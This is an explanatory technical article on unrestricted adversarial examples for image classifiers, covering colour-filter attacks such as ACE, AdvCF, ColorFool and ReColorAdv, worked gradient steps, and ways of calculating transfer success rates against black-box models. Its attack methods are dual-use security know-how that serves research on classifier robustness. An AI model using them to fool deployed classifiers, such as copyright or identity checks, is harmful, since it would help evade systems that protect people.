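# Transferability of unrestricted adversarial examples across black-box image classifiers

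## What is an unrestricted adversarial example, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that people label correctly but a classifier labels wrongly, and that may differ from any original photograph by any amount. For example, a picture of a dog under a heavy colour filter is one if viewers see a dog and the classifier outputs "cat". Such an image transfers if the attacker made it using one classifier and it also fools another whose inner workings the attacker cannot inspect. Transfer matters for security because commercial classifiers are usually closed to outsiders, so an attacker often has to work on a stand-in.

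### Classifiers, mistakes and access

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and outputs one score for each category it covers. *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) describes the standard case, a neural network whose scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, like probabilities. The predicted label is the category with the highest score. Many attacks work on the logits, which are the raw scores before the network converts them to that range.

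*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

The attacker's method depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the model's error fastest. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients but, according to Gilmer and colleagues, may still be able to send the model images and read the labels it returns, perhaps only a limited number of times.

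### The norm-bounded attack and the case against it

For years most research dealt with a narrower kind of adversarial example, one that stays close to a clean original. Write $F(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to image $x$, and $y$ for the true label. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, state the usual conditions on the changed image $x'$:

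$$F(x) = y, \qquad F(x') \neq y, \qquad D(x, x') \leq \varepsilon.$$

The original must be classified correctly, the changed image wrongly, and the distance $D$ between them must stay under a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. The distance is usually a norm, a standard measure of the size of a vector, applied here to the difference between the two images. A common choice is the $L_\infty$ norm, which *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines as the largest change to any single coordinate:

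$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max(|x'_1 - x_1|, \dots, |x'_n - x_n|).$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon$ is 8, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 levels. Other attacks measure the change by $L_0$, the number of changed pixels, or $L_2$, the straight-line distance from the original image.

A white-box attack under the $L_\infty$ limit is simple to run. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

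Goodfellow (2018) mentions in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. Norms also let researchers reuse existing labels. If $x'$ is very close to a photograph already labelled "dog", a researcher can assume that $x'$ still shows a dog without anyone having to look at it.

That assumption does not always hold. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to categorise 25 pictures of either handwritten digits or simple objects. Some participants saw unaltered images, while others saw images that the researchers had altered, within commonly used distance limits, to mislead both people and networks. When the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in the digit images, participants named the digit correctly only 3% of the time. The images were tiny and the alterations were designed to mislead people, and Sharif and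 colleagues note that earlier attacks may still have produced unnoticeable changes. If so, something other than the norm kept those changes unnoticeable.

The distance between two images can also be large when they look nearly the same. Hardly anyone would notice a photograph shifting sideways by one pixel, yet Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images this shift produces a large distance under any of these norms. Sharif and colleagues report that in two slightly rotated or shifted pictures that fool a network, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale that ends at 1. A limit tight enough to exclude visibly distorted images therefore also excludes many that look normal.

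Gilmer and colleagues had a more basic objection, that real attackers need not keep their changes small. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need an altered input that nobody could tell from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright check, but the audience will tolerate odd cropping as long as they can watch the fight. A person in disguise at a checkpoint has to look like a person, but the guard has no picture of the undisguised face for comparison. In cases like these, nobody compares the input with the original, so limiting the distance between them constrains the attacker for no reason. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a subtler change can help by giving the attacker better deniability or more time before detection. They criticize papers that claim to improve security,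 and do not object to studying small perturbations to learn how networks behave.

### Dropping the bound

The term goes back to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a contest with a cash prize. Defenders would submit a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers could then send it any image, without having to stay within a set distance of an original under some norm. An attack would count if the model confidently gave one label to an image that all the human judges agreed plainly showed the other object. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool. The contest was white-box, meaning every attacker could see the model's code and parameters, and it did not involve transfer. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) adopted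 the same term at about the same time, after earlier drafts had used "generative adversarial examples".

Later work on photographs usually states the problem in the form that Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, give it:

$$F(x') \neq y \quad \text{subject to } x' \text{ being natural}.$$

The first half is a computation that takes milliseconds. The second half is an English sentence, and no agreed formula stands behind it.

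Song and colleagues come closest to formalising it. They introduce an oracle $o$, which stands for human judgement and gives the true label of any image in a set $\mathcal{O}$ of images that look realistic to people. The unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier $f$ are then

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

This definition does not refer to an original image. It includes norm-bounded examples as a special case. Read literally, it also includes any ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, even when no attacker is involved, which makes it harder to measure what an attack has achieved.

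The definition also depends on $\mathcal{O}$, which is hard to specify and which researchers have defined differently. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) keeps the formula but admits any image with a recognisable class, however unrealistic. Gilmer and colleagues had already distinguished two requirements that the word "natural" tends to conflate. A content-preserving change can be as obvious as the attacker likes if the subject remains recognisable, while a non-suspicious input has to pass for a real one. A photograph of a dog recoloured bright green meets the first requirement and probably fails the second. Confusingly, Yuan and colleagues call their large colour changes "human-imperceptible", which can only mean that a viewer without the original would not suspect anything.

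In practice, people have to judge what an image shows. Song and colleagues showed each of their synthetic images to five paid online workers and took the majority vote. In two sets of digit images, every image fooled its classifier, so both attacks would have scored 100% without this check. The workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of cases. Annotators could also often tell which images were synthetic, picking them out of a pair 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Brown and colleagues' unanimity rule would presumably have let through fewer images than the majority vote did.

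*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition in which software scored the two preliminary rounds by multiplying each team's success rate by two approximate measures of naturalness. One measure compared the overall statistics of the attacked images with those of the clean ones, and the other estimated the perceptual distance between each attacked image and its original. For the final ranking, the organisers used human judges instead. Five annotators per image voted on whether its content had been preserved and graded its visual quality. The team GoodAdv had the lowest success rates of the eventual top five in both preliminary rounds, 46% and 76%, but finished second, which the organisers attributed to how good its images looked.

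The winning team, AdvRandom, said that the field has no precise mathematical measure of human perception. Although the contest set no norm limit, the team used a norm-bounded attack. For each image, it tried seven limits on the largest pixel change, from 4 to 64, and kept the smallest one that seemed likely to work. Removing the norm limit therefore does not by itself produce a new kind of image, because attackers can still choose to limit their changes.

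### What it means to transfer

A transfer attack needs a surrogate classifier $S$, which the attacker can inspect, and a target classifier $T$, which the attacker wants to fool but whose parameters they can't access. The attacker starts from a photograph with true label $y$ and adjusts it, using gradients only from $S$, until the adjusted image $x'$ satisfies $S(x') \neq y$ or time runs out. The attacker then submits $x'$ to $T$ once, without further changes. The attack has transferred if $T(x') \neq y$ and people still see $y$. In the untargeted case, the two models can make different mistakes, such as $S$ outputting "cat" and $T$ outputting "teapot".

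The models may differ in more than their parameters. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes transferability as success across models with different architectures and training data. A real attacker would usually know neither of these about the target. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the same sense, for an attack that requires only a surrogate and is used against unknown targets.

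Song and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2018, on handwritten digits. They took images made to fool one network, removed those that human annotators rejected, and fed the rest to other classifiers. The attacked network labelled none of these images correctly. A ResNet, which has a different design, still got 92.7% of them right, compared with 99.3% on ordinary digits. The worst affected of the other classifiers in this test fell from 95.8% to 77.1%. Song and colleagues call this moderate transferability, which seems too strong a description of the ResNet's result. All the classifiers had learned from the same set of digits, which should make transfer easier.

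In a transfer attack, unlike a query attack, the attacker submits only once. A query attacker sends the target an image, reads the output, changes the image accordingly and sends it again, perhaps thousands of times. Each output gives information about the target, and the final image fits that particular model. A transfer attacker gets no such feedback but can test images on other models first. AdvRandom made its images using one group of eight networks and used a second group of eight to decide when a change was large enough. This still counts as transfer because the competition's target models were not used to guide the process.

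The label "black-box" covers both kinds of attack, so results are easy to misread. Naderi, Goli and Kasaei (2021), in *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres*, use it to mean that the attacker can access only the model's output, and their attack minimises a quantity that includes the victim model's output probabilities. Yuan and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker has no information from the target and must rely on a surrogate. A black-box success rate in the first sense gives little information about transfer, and Naderi and colleagues test transfer separately.

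### The kinds of change attackers use

Geometric attacks rotate, shift or stretch the image. Naderi and colleagues' method imitates a change of camera angle and controls the whole distortion with three numbers.

Semantic attacks edit a meaningful attribute of the subject, such as a person's make-up or how far their mouth is open.

Some attackers use generative models to make adversarial images. Song and colleagues synthesised theirs from scratch with a generative network, which produces new images of a requested class. More recent attacks, including one by Pan and colleagues, rework an existing photograph with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in steps.

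Some attacks change an image's texture or fine detail. One blends in the texture of another image, while EdgeFool exaggerates fine detail much as a sharpening tool does.

Colour attacks change only the colours of the objects in an image, not their positions. The earliest randomly shifted the hue and saturation of the entire image until the classifier mislabelled it. Zhao and colleagues instead use gradients to tune a colour curve like those in photo-editing software. In one comparison, the largest pixel change was about 46 for their filter and 2 for two conventional norm-bounded attacks.

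## How does a filter-based attack change an image?

A filter-based attack applies one editing operation to a whole photograph and searches for settings that make the classifier mislabel it. In Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE), by Zhao and colleagues, the operation is a colour curve, which can, for example, darken shadows or strengthen contrast.

### The colour curve

A digital photograph stores three brightness values for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue (RGB). A colour curve replaces each value with a new one that depends only on the old one. Two pixels with the same amount of green therefore get the same new amount of green, wherever they are in the picture.

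ACE takes its curve from *Exposure* (2017), which describes a system for retouching photographs automatically. That system tunes its filters with gradients, so it needs a curve with adjustable numbers in it, and it approximates a smooth curve with a chain of straight pieces. Divide the brightness scale, which runs from 0 to 1, into $K$ equal intervals, and let the parameter $\theta_i$ be the amount by which the output rises across interval $i$. A brightness $x$ in interval $k$ becomes

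$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \theta_i + \big(Kx - (k-1)\big)\,\theta_k, \qquad 0 \le \theta_i \le 1, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{K} \theta_i = 1.$$

The sum is the total rise across all the intervals below $x$, and the other term adds the rise within the current interval up to $x$. No parameter is negative, so the curve never falls, and a brighter value never comes out darker than a dimmer one. The parameters add up to 1, so full brightness stays unchanged.

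If every parameter equals $1/K$, the output rises at the same rate everywhere and $F_\theta(x) = x$, so the image does not change. The attack starts from this identity setting.

Suppose $K = 4$ and the parameters are 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. A brightness of 0.2 lies 80% of the way across the first interval, 0.6 lies 40% of the way across the third, and 0.9 lies 60% of the way across the fourth:

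$$F(0.2) = 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.12$$

$$F(0.6) = 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.54$$

$$F(0.9) = 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.90$$

Applying this curve to all three colour channels makes an orange pixel with red 0.9, green 0.6 and blue 0.2 a slightly deeper orange. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, its green value drops by about 15 levels and its blue value by about 20. The largest drop is about 25 levels, for every brightness from 0.25 to 0.5. These changes all exceed the limit of a norm-bounded attack that allows 8 levels, but a viewer would probably take the result for a photograph with somewhat more contrast.

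*Exposure* uses eight pieces, which it reports is enough for typical retouching because professionals' adjustments are usually subtle. ACE uses 64, so an attacker's curve can have much finer bends than a person retouching a photograph would normally draw.

### The margin loss and ACE's penalty

To search for a good curve, the attacker needs a number that falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. ACE uses the margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner had introduced for a norm-bounded attack. Write $Z(x')_i$ for the logit (raw score) of class $i$ on the changed image, and $l$ for the correct class. The loss is

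$$f(x') = \max\Big(Z(x')_l - \max_{i \neq l} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

If the logit for "dog" is 7.0 and the best competitor is "cat" at 6.2, the margin is 0.8. Once "cat" overtakes "dog", the margin is negative and the classifier is wrong. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far below zero the attack tries to push the margin. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling as soon as another class ties with "dog". The loss does not depend on choosing a particular wrong class, so it suits an untargeted attack.

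Minimising the margin alone would let the curve take any shape. ACE therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the identity setting:

$$\min_\theta \; f\big(F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(\theta_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2.$$

In the worked example, the first parameter is 0.1 below the identity value and the third is 0.1 above it, so the sum of squares is 0.02. Zhao and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 5, which makes the penalty 0.1. Under ACE, this curve would be better than no change if it lowered the margin by more than 0.1.

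When Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty by setting $\lambda = 0$, the attack succeeded more often on the model they were attacking but produced unrealistic colours. A penalty weight that was too large weakened the attack.

The penalty also depends on $K$. Splitting every piece of the four-piece curve into 16 equal parts gives the same curve with 64 pieces. The resulting image is identical, but the sum of squares falls from 0.02 to 0.00125. Zhao and colleagues found that more pieces slightly increased the success rate on the attacked model, which they attributed to finer control over colour. At a fixed $\lambda$, some of the gain may come from the weaker penalty.

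### AdvCF's bound

*Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) presents ACE's successor, Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF), which uses the same curve. AdvCF keeps every parameter between $1/K$ and $\varepsilon/K$ instead of using a penalty. It divides the parameters by their sum before drawing the curve, so the output still ends at 1. In the main experiments, $K$ is 64 and $\varepsilon$ is 16, so no parameter can exceed 16 times its starting value.

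Because of the division, only the ratios between parameters matter. AdvCF would produce the curve in the worked example with the values 0.25, 0.417, 0.583 and 0.417. The largest is about 2.3 times the smallest, so any $\varepsilon$ above that ratio allows the curve.

Zhao (2020), in *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter*, argues that this bound on the filter's parameters need not be tight, because the filter changes the image uniformly even when the changes are large. The published setting is loose. It allows a curve with the lowest 80% of its parameters at the floor and the rest at the ceiling, which lowers a brightness of 0.8 to about 0.2, a drop of roughly 150 levels out of 255. The parameter bound therefore also limits how much pixels can change, but the limit is so wide that it rules out very little.

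Uniformity doesn't guarantee an attractive picture either. Zhao entered the bounded filter in a 2020 contest to lower an automatic image-quality model's scores while keeping photographs attractive. For each of 20 images, seven people chose the three most appealing of 13 competing versions. Each of Zhao's four bounded entries got between 2 and 7 of a possible 140 choices, where random choice would have given about 32. Zhao blames strong, over-coloured filters and suggests that the quality model resists smooth colour changes better than object classifiers do. If so, the filter would produce better-looking images in an attack on a classifier than it did in the contest.

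### One gradient step

Suppose three brightness values in one colour channel are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with $K = 4$ and all parameters at 0.25. The attacker runs the image through the surrogate and computes the derivative of the margin with respect to each value. If the derivatives are $+1$, $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, darkening either of the first two values or brightening the third would lower the margin.

A norm-bounded attack would now do that, but a filter attack first has to convert the pixel responses into one value for each of the four parameters. The output for a brightness $x$ depends on each $\theta_j$ through the fraction of interval $j$ that lies below $x$. For 0.6 these fractions are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. For 0.2 they are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, and for 0.9 they are 1, 1, 1 and 0.6. Multiplying each set by its pixel's response and summing over the pixels gives 0.8, 0, $-0.3$ and $-0.3$.

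AdvCF needs one correction. Raising all four parameters by the same amount from the identity setting changes nothing, because AdvCF divides by their sum. Subtracting the average, 0.05, takes this into account and leaves the gradient

$$g = (0.75,\; -0.05,\; -0.35,\; -0.35).$$

AdvCF moves the parameters against the gradient, after scaling it to length 1:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

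The length of $g$ is 0.9. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.3, the parameters become 0, 0.267, 0.367 and 0.367. The first is below the floor of 0.25, so AdvCF raises it to 0.25. The parameters now sum to 1.25, and dividing each by this sum gives 0.2, 0.213, 0.293 and 0.293. Although the floor kept the first parameter at 0.25, its share fell from 0.25 to 0.2 because the others grew.

The new curve changes the three values to 0.16, 0.531 and 0.883. To a first approximation, the margin drops by 0.066. Brightening the third value would have lowered the margin further, but the curve darkened it slightly. All the pixels share one curve, so the attacker has to accept some unhelpful changes as long as the margin falls overall.

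AdvCF then computes a new gradient at the filtered image and repeats. It always applies the latest curve to the original photograph, so the finished image has gone through only one filter, which anyone could reproduce in photo-editing software. ACE works the same way but uses its penalty instead of the floor and ceiling. It runs Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, for up to 500 steps. Zhao and colleagues report a time of about two seconds per image, processing images in batches on a 2016-generation graphics processor.

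### How many numbers does the attacker control?

The papers do not make entirely clear whether red, green and blue share a curve. The ACE paper gives $K$ as the total number of parameters and has the filter operate on the three channels in parallel, which suggests one shared curve with 64 parameters. *Exposure*, however, lists separate red, green and blue curves. The AdvCF paper by Zhao and colleagues and Zhao's contest entry both describe the channels as processed independently, which would fit three separate curves and 192 parameters but could also mean that one curve acts on each channel in turn.

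A grey pixel has equal values in all three colour channels, so a curve shared by the channels always turns it into another grey. Separate curves let an attacker tint a grey road blue.

With either a shared curve or three separate curves, the attack adjusts far fewer numbers than a norm-bounded attack, which can change every value in the image separately. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size in the ImageNet-compatible dataset that Zhao and colleagues used, has 268,203 values. That is about 4,190 values for every parameter of a shared curve, or about 1,400 for every parameter of three separate curves.

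Zhao and colleagues found that gradient search on the same filter did better than trying random settings, with far fewer attempts, even though the filter has so few parameters. Adding pieces widened the gap because the finer control helped gradient search, while the larger number of combinations hurt random search. In the AdvCF experiments, random search stayed well behind even with ten times as many trials.

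Zhao and colleagues also describe two ways to make the filter look better. The first replaces ACE's penalty with the distance to a copy of the photograph in a popular Instagram style, to guide the search towards an attractive result. The attack still tunes the curve rather than applying a preset filter. The second gives each region of the image its own curve, with a heavier penalty where viewers expect a particular colour. In a picture of a cat on a blanket, changing the blanket's colours looked more realistic than changing the cat's, since blankets come in any colour.

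### Random shifts of hue and colour

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes the first attack in this family, which changes an image using only two numbers. The attack converts the image from RGB to HSV, which describes a colour by its hue (the position on a colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue amounts). It then adds the same random shift $\delta_H$ to the hue of every pixel and another random shift $\delta_S$ to the saturation of every pixel, leaving the value unchanged.

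Shifting the orange pixel from the worked example half a turn around the colour wheel makes it a clear blue (red 0.2, green 0.5, blue 0.9), whereas ACE's example curve only deepened the orange. The largest of the three amounts is still 0.9 after the shift.

The search uses no gradients. On trial $i$ of at most $N = 1{,}000$, it draws the hue shift from the whole colour wheel and the saturation shift from the range $-i/N$ to $i/N$, then checks the classifier's label. It stops at the first misclassification. The saturation range grows slowly from zero because extreme values make the picture nearly grey or garish.

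Hosseini and Poovendran justify the method by people's "shape bias", the tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour, so that a blue frog is still recognisable as a frog. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, where it cut the VGG16 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift was enough to fool the network on more than 14% of the images. These were query attacks, so the figures do not measure transfer.

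A blue person or a purple lawn will look suspicious even if people still recognise the object. Keeping the HSV value fixed doesn't help much, because pure yellow and pure blue have the same value although yellow looks far brighter. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, object that people can easily tell these images from real ones. The attack is still used as a simple baseline, for example in *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of unrestricted adversarial examples, which calls it SemAdv.

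*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2020) keeps the random search but protects the parts of a picture where viewers would notice a strange colour. A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a type of object or surface, first finds people, vegetation, water and sky. ColorFool then works in the Lab colour system, where $a$ runs from green to red and $b$ from blue to yellow, and never changes the lightness, $L$.

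ColorFool leaves the colours of people unchanged. For vegetation, it draws shifts that would leave the region between green and yellow, and for water and sky it draws shifts towards green and blue. The colours of everything else, such as walls and curtains, may move anywhere on the $a$ and $b$ scales. To avoid drastic changes in early trials, the attack multiplies each shift by $n/N$, where $n$ is the current trial number and $N$ is the maximum number of trials. Each region gets its own shift, so two pixels with the same original colour can end up with different colours, which cannot happen with a single colour curve.

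These protections only slightly reduce the success rate of a direct attack. On ImageNet photographs, ColorFool fooled ResNet50, the network it attacked, 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for a version without the special treatment of regions.

ColorFool's protections depend on the list of protected things and the accuracy of the segmentation. A school bus is not on the list, so ColorFool may turn a yellow one purple. The colour ranges can also be wrong for a particular image. An orange sunset lies on the red and yellow sides of the two scales, and the rule for sky pushes it towards green and blue, which might well look less natural than leaving it alone. When Zhao and colleagues inspected ColorFool's images, they found unrealistic colours on unprotected objects and visible flaws where the segmentation had misplaced a boundary.

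### A smooth map over colour space

ReColorAdv again applies one rule to the whole image, but the rule is more flexible than a curve. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, define a function $f$ that takes all three components of a colour and returns a new colour. Every pixel of the same colour changes in the same way. ACE's curve is a special case in which each new component depends only on its own old value. ReColorAdv can change the red component differently in a bright orange and in a dark purple.

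The attacker cannot store a new colour for every possible old one, so ReColorAdv stores new colours only at the points of a regular grid in three-dimensional colour space. These stored colours are the attack's parameters. Any other colour falls inside a small cube of the grid, and trilinear interpolation computes its new colour as a weighted average of the new colours stored at the cube's eight corners, with more weight on the nearer corners.

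Two constraints keep the result plausible. The first limits how far a colour may move along each dimension, and the attack enforces it by cutting back anything that goes too far. The other concerns smoothness. For every grid point $g_j$ and each of its neighbours $g_k$, the attack penalises the difference between their shifts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}(f) = \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(j)} \big\| (f(g_j) - g_j) - (f(g_k) - g_k) \big\|_2.$$

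ReColorAdv penalises changing similar colours by different amounts. If green gets lighter, yellow-green has to get lighter by a similar amount to keep the penalty low. The attack uses gradient descent to minimise a margin loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

The colour system also affects how realistic the altered image looks. Laidlaw and Feizi prefer CIELUV, which separates brightness from colour and spaces colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look to people. In their comparison, the same attack left bright green blotches in RGB but looked more realistic in CIELUV. They also tried HSV, which Hosseini and Poovendran's attack uses, but found that it matched perception poorly and was difficult to use with gradients.

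ReColorAdv limits how far each colour can move, so it is arguably a norm-bounded attack in a different coordinate system. Researchers usually group it with unrestricted attacks, and its large changes give them some reason to. When Zhao and colleagues ran it with a limit of 16/255, the largest pixel change they measured was 64 levels in RGB, perhaps because the limit applied in CIELUV. The changes tend to affect brightness more than colour, and in the AdvCF paper Zhao and colleagues compare the results to faded pictures.

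### A recolouring network

The attacks described so far shift a photograph's existing colours, but cAdv, from Bhattad and colleagues, discards them and recolours the image. It keeps only the lightness channel, a black-and-white version of the image, and feeds it to a neural network trained to colour such pictures plausibly. An umbrella in a black-and-white photograph could originally have been red or green, and the attacker looks for a plausible colouring that makes the classifier mislabel the image.

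The colouring network accepts hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen positions, and a mask that marks those positions. cAdv uses gradients to adjust the hints and the mask but leaves the network unchanged, so the network keeps what it has learned about natural colouring.

Bhattad and colleagues first tried adjusting the colouring network's weights. This was the easiest version to optimise, but it produced unrealistic colours because nothing forced the altered network to colour naturally. In one image, the road turned from grey to blue and the classifier labelled the image "tench", a fish that usually appears near blue water in photographs, although the car on the road was still obvious. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the attack as fine-tuning the colouring network, but that matches only this abandoned version.

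cAdv chooses which colours to preserve by measuring the entropy, or uncertainty, of the colouring network's predictions for each pixel. Roads are nearly always grey, so the predictions there are concentrated on a few colours and have low entropy, while an umbrella could be almost any colour and has high entropy. The attack divides the image into eight clusters by colour and finds those with the lowest average entropy. It takes its starting hints from the original colours in those clusters, which keeps the road grey but lets the umbrella change colour.

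Bhattad and colleagues chose 50 hints from the four least uncertain clusters. More hints generally keep the colours closer to the original, but with 500 the results often looked unrealistic again, because it was hard to match so many fixed colours and fool the classifier at the same time.

This makes cAdv the least transparent of the attacks. Its hints and mask nominally have as many entries as the image has colour values, which is 150,528 for the 224-by-224 images that the colouring network can handle. The network's training keeps the colours natural, but no formula defines that constraint. Zhao and colleagues found that cAdv sometimes left abnormal stains of colour. Later attacks have used other sources of plausible colours, such as the library of realistic colour distributions that guides Yuan and colleagues' Natural Color Fool.

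### The attacks compared

| Attack | Parameter space | Search method | Naturalness constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 64 curve parameters, or 192 if each channel has its own curve | Gradient descent with Adam | Penalty for moving away from the identity curve |
| AdvCF | Same curve, divided by the parameter sum | Gradient descent with clipping | Each parameter between $1/K$ and $\varepsilon/K$ |
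| Semantic Adversarial Examples | One hue shift and one saturation shift | Random, up to 1,000 trials | Value unchanged, small saturation shifts first |
| ColorFool | Two colour shifts per image region | Random, with growing shifts | Lightness and people unchanged, set ranges for vegetation, water and sky |
| ReColorAdv | A new colour for each point of a colour grid | Gradient descent with clipping | Limit on each colour's movement, penalty for uneven shifts |
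| cAdv | Colour hints and their positions | Gradient descent with Adam | A pretrained colouring network, hints from regions with predictable colours |

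## How is transfer success calculated?

After an attack, a researcher gives each finished image to the target model and checks the label it returns. To turn these checks into a percentage, the researcher must decide which images to count and what to call a success. These choices vary between papers, so the same experiment can have several success rates.

### Raw, conditional and other rates

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 photographs, the target classifier labels 900 correctly and 100 wrongly before the attack. The attack makes it mislabel 180 of the 900. Of the 100 it had already mislabeled, 50 keep the same wrong label, 30 get a different wrong label, and 20 happen to get the correct one.

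The raw error rate $a$ is the share of all attacked images that the target mislabels. Let $x_i$ be an original, $x'_i$ its attacked version, $y_i$ the true label and $N$ the number of images. Then

$$a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[T(x'_i) \neq y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the invented test, $a$ is 260 out of 1,000, or 26%. The same calculation on the originals gives the clean error $e$, here 10%, so the attack did not cause all of the 26%.

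The conditional success rate $c$ leaves out the images that the target had wrong from the start. If $\mathcal{C}_T$ is the set of originals that the target labels correctly,

$$c = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_T|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}_T} \mathbf{1}\big[T(x'_i) \neq y_i\big],$$

which is 180 out of 900, or 20%. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, use this formula for classifiers that judge whether a picture of a face is genuine. They want to separate the failures an attack causes from those that were already there, which makes it easier to compare targets of different accuracy. The drawback is that each target now has its own set of test images, and a more accurate target's set will tend to include harder ones.

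A third option is to count any change of prediction, right or wrong:

$$f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[T(x'_i) \neq T(x_i)\big].$$

In the invented test, $f$ is 23%, including the 20 images that the attack corrected. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses $f$ to measure transfer for an attack that draws thin coloured bars over a photograph. It tests 500 images that "the clean model" classifies correctly. If the target model also classifies all 500 correctly, $f$ equals the conditional rate. If only the source model does, a switch from one wrong label to another counts as a success.

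In the ACE paper, Zhao and colleagues count only images on which the surrogate and the target made the same prediction before the attack. If the two models agreed on 850 images and the attack changed the target's prediction on 153 of them, the transfer success rate would be 18%. Two models can agree on a wrong label, so the set may include images that both misclassified before the attack. This rule also excludes every image that the target gets right and the surrogate gets wrong.

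The set of images therefore changes with each pair of models. The paper doesn't give the size of these sets, but readers can work it out for some pairs from the reported success rates. Zhao and colleagues report rates to two decimal places for seven attacks from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, and 889 is the only set size up to 1,000 for which all seven rates correspond to whole numbers of images. ACE's rate of 16.42% is 146 images out of 889. For AlexNet, an older and weaker network, the only size that fits is 625. ACE's rate of 41.12% is 257 of those images, and the other 375 photographs are left out of the calculation.

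### Counting only images that fooled the surrogate

All these rates can include images on which the attack failed against its own surrogate. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) excludes them and asks how often an image that fools the white-box model also fools the black-box one:

$$u = \frac{\text{number of images that fool both } S \text{ and } T}{\text{number of images that fool } S}.$$

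If the attack fools the surrogate on 800 of the invented photographs and the target mislabels 224 of those, $u$ is 28%. The same experiment has now given rates of 26%, 20%, 23%, 18% and 28%.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also prefers a conditional probability to a joint probability, which is the share of all images that meet every condition at once. It argues that a joint probability also depends on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack works on the source model.

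That is a good argument if the aim is to learn how mistakes carry over between models. An attacker with a fixed set of images may care more about how many of them fool the target. Suppose one attack fools the surrogate on 900 of 1,000 images, and 270 of those also fool the target. Another fools the surrogate on 500 of the 1,000, and 200 of those also fool the target. The second attack has the higher $u$, 40% against 30%, but gives the attacker fewer usable images.

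It is often impossible to tell from published totals which attack has the higher $u$, the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. In the AdvCF paper by Zhao and colleagues, ColorFool succeeds on 60.2% of images against Inception-v3, the surrogate, and on 41.6% against ResNet-50. If both figures cover the same 1,000 images, the images that fool ResNet-50 could include many or very few of those that fool Inception-v3, so $u$ could be anything from 3% to 69%. AdvCF succeeds on 88.7% and 35.8%, so its $u$ would be between 28% and 40%.

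*The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) divides the success rate on the unknown classifier by the rate on the known one. This ratio can exceed 1, typically because the known classifier is harder to fool. For example, ColorFool's success rate on AlexNet was 69.6%, which gives a ratio of 1.16. An attack can get a higher ratio by doing worse on the known classifier, so the ratio is hard to interpret without both success rates.

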